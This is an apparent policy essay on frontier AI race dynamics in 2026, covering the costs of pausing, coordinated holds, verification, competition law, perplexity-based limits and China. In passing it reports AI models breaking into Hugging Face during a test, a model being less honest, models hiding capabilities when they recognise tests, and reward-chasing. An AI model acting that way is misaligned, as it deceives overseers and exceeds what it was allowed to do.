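Models also differ on who suffers from a developer's carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer bears the risk, so a careful one might win by waiting for its rival to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's disaster ruins both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of impatience, the risk each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The distinction matters for policy because liability could make developers pay for the risk they impose on others without making them less eager to win.

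In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Executives with a board and a legal department may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but the result suggests that a careful developer may become less careful if it falls behind.

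### How close the rivals are

The first premise of the argument is largely right. Amodei wrote in an October post on X that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

The release dates give a rough check on this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release on 9 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which a source had described as "Mythos-like", followed on 9 July. If the models were equivalent and Anthropic could have started selling in April, it would have had 93 days without a comparable competitor. It gave up 63 of those days voluntarily, and the US government suspended Fable 5 for more than half of the remaining 30.

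The models may not have been equivalent. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits Anthropic Leads AI Race* reports that on the day GPT-5.6 launched, Musk wrote that nobody else had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. His company xAI competes with both developers. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* later described OpenAI as close behind Anthropic by some measures.

Chinese developers are further back, but only by months. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In October, Anthropic said Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and eight months after its staff began using it.

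A follower that can catch up with the leader in six months may still need much longer to overtake it. The follower can learn from the leader's published work and its models' answers, but has nobody to copy once it catches up. Thezvi therefore thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself if American companies slowed down.

### Whether rivals hold back too

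The second premise is only partly true. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. That week Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

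So two close rivals held back that summer without a binding agreement. But each had its own incidents to deal with, so this isn't good evidence that either would pause because the other did.

Other companies showed less interest in slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. According to Expansión's *“Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro”: OpenAI retrasa su modelo de IA* (2026), Trump, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang did not accept Altman and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it has its own reasons to want them to keep building.

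OpenAI held back again in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) described this as a rare case of a major AI company calling off a release over safety. Fear of falling behind evidently doesn't always lead a company to release a model, at least when its own tests show that the model is less honest than the one it would replace.

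### What holding back has cost

Anthropic's results show no clear sign that holding Mythos back hurt its business. By May, while the model was still restricted, the company's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. It also raised $65 billion that month at a valuation of $965 billion, according to International Business Times. Anthropic might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but Mint reports that demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, was already causing outages and a shortage of computing power in the spring. Because Anthropic could barely serve its existing customers, it had less to lose by keeping another product off the market.

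Customers seem to have objected more to the safeguards than to the wait. Mint reports that some Claude users balked at Fable 5's restrictions after it went on sale, while businesses trying to cut costs turned to Chinese open-weight models for some tasks. Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it, and that biologists joke about them. These accounts don't include the number of customers Anthropic lost, and those who left probably did so largely because of price.

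OpenAI said its security work in the summer had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's August announcement didn't mention competitors or lost sales, but a delay to research puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep working. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic was earning $15 million about every three hours in May, so for companies of this size the lost research time probably matters much more than the bill. OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing expense, and the company said it would not charge customers for it.

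Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that the delay to its next training run made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding it. The delay was also partly public already. Investors who bought the shares in November had access to Anthropic's October prospectus, which disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

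If the argument is right, a cautious developer should also lose staff and influence. There is little public data on staff, but Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. Restricting Mythos seems to have increased Anthropic's influence. Organisations lobbied for access, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office responded to the model by calling for a German AI safety institute.

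The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that holding back a model always ruins the developer. But these holds lasted between a few weeks and a few months, and the companies kept selling other models throughout. A developer that stopped improving its models for two years would probably fare much worse.

### Whether the world ends up no safer

A developer's restraint can still reduce some risks even if its rivals are close and keep going. Whether it reduces a particular risk depends on how the harm would occur.

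The pessimistic argument is fairly strong for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can switch to a rival's model once it is good enough. Until then, the restriction gives the developer time, which Anthropic used to build Fable 5's safeguards.

A developer that holds back can reduce the risk of accidents inside its own company even if its competitors continue. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because of a test that OpenAI ran. If OpenAI had not run that test, no competitor would have run it instead. If four developers each had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident every year, the annual chance of at least one accident would be 7.8%, and it would fall to 5.9% if one developer stopped. Some of that benefit would disappear if the other three hired its staff, bought its chips and ran more tests.

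The third possibility is that the developers' models become dangerous in the same way, because nobody knows how to control AI beyond some level of capability. In that case, a company that stopped would delay the danger by at most its lead over the next company, unless stopping persuaded others to do the same or gave researchers time to solve the problem.

### Racing to the top

Amodei responds to the collective action problem by arguing that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". A developer at the frontier shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it because employees, customers and journalists come to expect it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that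 practice.

Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and thezvi credits Anthropic with promising access for embedded evaluators before OpenAI did the same. It is harder to show that Anthropic caused these changes, because regulators were also asking for frameworks, and OpenAI had launched its trusted access programme for cyber defenders two months before Project Glasswing.

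Competitors can also copy a developer that abandons a safety commitment, as Williams and Freund feared they would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If Anthropic's example influences competitors as much as Amodei believes, they are also more likely to follow it when it backs out of a commitment.

The main objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to set an example, and each one gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension", since being ahead makes its example more powerful but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and his October post listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

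Thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and pulls others into both races. That would be worthwhile if the best safety practices were adequate, but thezvi considers Anthropic's own still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example from second place, though less effectively. This weakens the case for being first, because a company slightly behind the frontier could keep much of its influence while speeding up the race less.

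A related defence of leading, described in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, is the hope that a safety-focused developer will get well ahead, then slow down to work on safety as AI comes close to automating AI research. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this, since a leader with a larger lead can take more care. But the strategy works only if the company does slow down at that point, when it will face the same commercial pressures as before, and probably stronger ones.

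AI's growing role in research makes a lead harder to give up. Tech Trenches describes a review in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If those figures are right, each month a developer goes without using its best model for research sets it back more than it used to. Pausing sales alone doesn't slow research in this way, which may be one reason companies find it easier to withhold a model from customers than from their own researchers.

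### The case for halting alone

Some critics want a leading developer to stop improving its models without waiting for anyone else. In one version, Anthropic would stop all capability work for three months, assign its whole staff to safety, let outsiders verify the halt and invite its competitors to join.

Supporters hope the three-month halt would change what other people do, though they don't expect it to solve the technical problem. A company that gave up revenue because it feared losing control of its models would be harder to dismiss than one that published another essay. Hassabis and Altman have both suggested that they might stop if others did, and a halt would test whether they meant it. Governments might also act, as some did after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Slower competitors could catch up a little in three months, but probably not enough to take the lead.

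There is also a moral argument for holding back. If an AI company believes that continuing carries a serious chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk, then the company, like anyone else, isn't excused because a competitor would take the same risk.

Opponents reply that a company can make such a gesture only once, because if nobody follows, it has to restart and its next warning will carry less weight. Restricting Mythos impressed governments partly because the danger was specific and experts could check the flaws the model had found. A halt over a more general fear of losing control might look like a publicity stunt, especially if the company resumed three months later with little to show for it. Opponents also think the company would do more good by keeping its staff, revenue and access to governments until a wider agreement became possible.

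That last reply has a weakness. A company can make it at any time, because its influence might always be greater later. To be convincing, the company would have to say in advance what evidence would make it stop.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise that moment, or stop if it did, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined.

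Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work would take. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks to secure its weights and still be ahead when it resumes. If learning to control much more capable models takes years, as Lifland expects, no developer has a large enough lead to do the work alone. A unilateral halt would then be worthwhile only if it persuaded others to stop.

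## Agreements to hold back together

A developer that expects its rivals to carry on could ask them to stop too. In the two-developer game, a bare promise would change nothing, because each developer would still gain by breaking it. An agreement to hold back needs four things:

- A shared trigger: a measurement or event that tells every developer when to stop, and another that tells them when they can resume.
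- Verification: a way for each developer to find out whether the others have stopped.
- A cost for breaking the agreement that is larger than the gain.
- Coverage of every developer that could reach the dangerous capability while the others wait.

With better verification, a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating. Suppose a developer would gain $4 billion by secretly continuing a training run, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. Only a fine above $8 billion would deter the developer. If the chance of detection rose to 90%, a fine of about $4.5 billion would be enough. SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below either figure.

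The longer an agreement lasts, the more developers it has to cover. A three-month hold needs only the developers within three months of the frontier, probably a few American companies. A two-year hold also needs the Chinese developers, and perhaps companies that don't exist yet.

### Earlier schemes

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, set out one of the first detailed schemes. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. They then study the capability, add precautions and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, in which developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause, have a single auditor test all their models, or be legally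 required to pause.

Under this scheme, OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities would also have stopped related work at Anthropic and Google. A joint pause would have let OpenAI keep its lead while it built safeguards. But the other companies would have had to stop because of a test they had not run themselves, and they could not have examined the model to check the result.

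In 2023, OpenAI instead proposed limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year. It also expected the world to need an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and could restrict its deployment.

### The call for a brake and the employees' letter

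In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark told CNN that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to Quartz, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic did not say what those conditions should be.

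Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep its conditional pledge to hold back, because at least one rival would always refuse. The objection is fair if the pledge requires every rival to join. A conditional promise could still help developers whose only obstacle is distrust of each other, but they need a way to check whether the others are holding back.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later put the number of signatories at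 1,324.

The letter's signatories asked for tools to slow AI development to be built, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, listed what he would do with the time, including developing better methods for seeing inside models, giving outside auditors practice and preparing against biological attack. The researcher Geoffrey Irving thought the danger already justified stopping individually, without waiting for such tools.

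Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. The letter probably made it easier for executives to say so publicly, but it did not commit their companies to anything.

### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on AI progress, and those democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation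 that would bankrupt them.

In November Amodei turned part of the plan into five principles for a US law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
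5. The government can block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic wants a law because one company that backs out of a voluntary promise can put the public at risk. Under that law, states could add stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

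The waiting period has the simplest trigger. If a company finished training a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to build a successor until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer wait. A government agency could extend the period. All US developers would wait the same length of time, so none would fall behind another by obeying. Anthropic risks falling behind with its own 14-day trial. Regulators would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. To stop a company from avoiding the rule through many small upgrades, they could compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

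Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For these estimates, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

The fifth principle requires harder judgements, because regulators would have to decide how dangerous a capability is and whether a company's safeguards have improved enough to match it. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since an inspector can count chips more easily than judge a safety argument. However, researchers can still make faster progress with the same chips by finding more efficient methods.

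The first two principles could produce documents that change nothing. Thezvi doubts that a law could specify risk assessments that xAI or Meta couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for California's law separate from its main safety policy. Whether the assessments change anything depends on what happens when a model does badly. Amodei would let the government block the model, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

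The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes a similar power. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties if the company refused. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the obligations grow with company size, and that only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers for continuing assessment. This spares start-ups, but a smaller company that reached the frontier cheaply would avoid the strictest checks.

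Others think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would also need a trigger, because officials would have to recognise such a system before a company finished building it.

### A limit based on perplexity

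On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a short text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 62.5% and 25%. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, or one in eight. Perplexity is the cube root of eight, which is 2, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give 90%, 80% and 50%, for a perplexity of 1.41. A perfect predictor would score 1. For a text of n tokens:

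perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

Developers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for text from the company's internal code:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Use written reasoning productively |
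| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone uses the model, without guessing which dangerous ability will appear. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply to abilities that nobody has yet written a test for.

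Pachocki did not set the first limit. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but he did not specify how developers would measure success or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman added that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models. They also wanted to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improved. InfoCom noted that they left enforcement and the role of governments open.

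### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model gives the example text the same 12.5% probability but divides it into two tokens instead of three. Its perplexity is the square root of eight, or 2.83, although it predicted the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead. A probability of one in eight corresponds to three bits, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.25 bits per byte.

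Scores also depend on the choice of text. Routine computer code is easier to predict than a poem, and a company's model may do unusually well on code that resembles its training data. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this comparison worked because Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's private test text. Giving the text to every developer would let a careless or dishonest one train on it. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run the tests itself, but companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models.

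Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, developers would have to set later limits closer together.

### What the score misses

Perplexity measures a model after pretraining. It does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning or from letting the model reason at length before it answers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the results:

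| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss as each other, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

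Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Developers could manipulate loss once it determined what they were allowed to build. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine capability tests after training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a wait before internal use.

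Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses reasoning and wanted other measurements alongside it, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. But capability tests come after the developer has built the model, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Developers could use perplexity as an early limit and capability tests as a later one, and stop at whichever they reached first.

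Training computation would be a worse trigger than either. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would not have applied to them.

Of the 2026 proposals, Amodei's comes closest to meeting all four requirements:

| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Cost of breaking it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call, June | "Same conditions", not named | Each developer can check the others | None named | Leading developers in several countries |
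| Pacing letter, July | None yet | Tools to be developed | None | International, if governments join |
| Amodei's principles, November | Completion of a more capable model, or a threshold passed without matching safeguards | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block training or deployment | Frontier companies under US law |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Perplexity and other tests, at a level not yet set | Not settled | Not settled | Any frontier developer that agrees |

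### Checking that the others have stopped

Inspectors could start with computing records. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity. If a company with 500,000 chips reports that 400,000 serve customers and 50,000 do safety research, inspectors would ask what the other 50,000 are doing. They would also have to check the reported figures, which is harder. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when it serves customers, so inspectors may not be able to tell the two uses apart from power readings.

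Anthropic acknowledged in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Its later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how the company divides its computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic published a first set of figures and planned to let embedded evaluators monitor them.

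Those evaluators would work somewhat like the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Their findings would help rivals only if the rivals believed them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty of convincing them. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

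That is a sensible reason to keep research secret, but it means competitors in a joint hold would have to trust the evaluators' verdict without seeing the evidence. They would have more reason to do so if the same organisation worked inside every company, under the same rules, and no company could dismiss it.

The need for verification also limits which triggers an agreement can use. Inspectors can probably detect a large pretraining run more easily than anything else. Delaying the use of a new model in research slows progress more than delaying a pretraining run does, but only someone inside the company can check which model its programmers are using.

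Verification between rival countries would require inspectors with a right of entry. A Chinese company is unlikely to admit evaluators chosen by American companies, and vice versa. The Toda Peace Institute has proposed a United Nations process that would draw on experience with arms control to design methods that could work when governments distrust each other. Inspectors would have to confirm what a data centre was doing without learning its commercial or military secrets.

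### Competition law

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a customer could argue that the delay had denied it a better or cheaper model. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

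Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a major obstacle to their scheme. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI announced the same month that it would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It said standards should cover when to slow or stop development.

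Companies take less legal risk when they share safety methods or publish loss figures than when they agree not to train before a certain date. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as limits each company could adopt on its own. That is legally safer than a contract, but a court might still infer an agreement if rivals discussed a limit and then all stopped at it.

A law that required every developer to wait would avoid the competition-law problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. But Congress moves slowly, and Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, suggested using an existing law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19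 pandemic. Hammond's version would let AI companies share safety practices, fund an independent verifier, report incidents and carry out coordinated delays.

This could work faster than new legislation, but it needs the cooperation of an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown. The White House Accord shows that the administration will support shared audits, but it does not include any agreement to stop.

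### The dispute over China

Amodei thinks the United States can slow its own developers without letting China overtake them. In his November essay, he said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He would protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending Chinese access to data centres outside China and preventing the theft or copying of models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that he urged Congress to pass three bills on chip and equipment controls.

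The delay from the waiting period alone would probably be shorter than that lead. If the waiting period postponed the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, as Lifland estimates, and Chinese developers continued at their current speed, a nine-month lead would shrink to 4 to 5.5 months and a six-month lead to 1 to 2.5 months. The remaining lead might be larger, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

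Domestic pacing looks less adequate if the safety work takes longer. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is more time than the lead he describes, so export controls would have to widen the lead or China would have to slow down too. He supports talks with China, and he welcomed a White House agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could be used for the step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme where developers learn that a rival has found something dangerous.

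Lifland expects the safety work to take many years and thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means. This plan accounts better than Amodei's for how long the safety work may take, but the pause would begin before anyone knew whether China would respond or how to verify a deal.

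Trump opposes any slowdown. He replied to the September essay that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and customers could switch to their models. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. Export controls therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but may make an agreement harder to reach, unless American negotiators offer to relax them in return for inspections.

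Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules designed around developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Amuse on X worried instead that a shortage of licensed assessors could keep a new developer waiting until its money ran out.

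Whether an agreement to hold back protects the leading developers depends on its design. A complete freeze would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. A capability limit would stop only the developers that had reached it, so Google, Meta and the Chinese companies could catch up while the leaders waited. China would therefore have more reason to accept a capability limit than a freeze, but American officials who want to keep the lead would have more reason to reject it.
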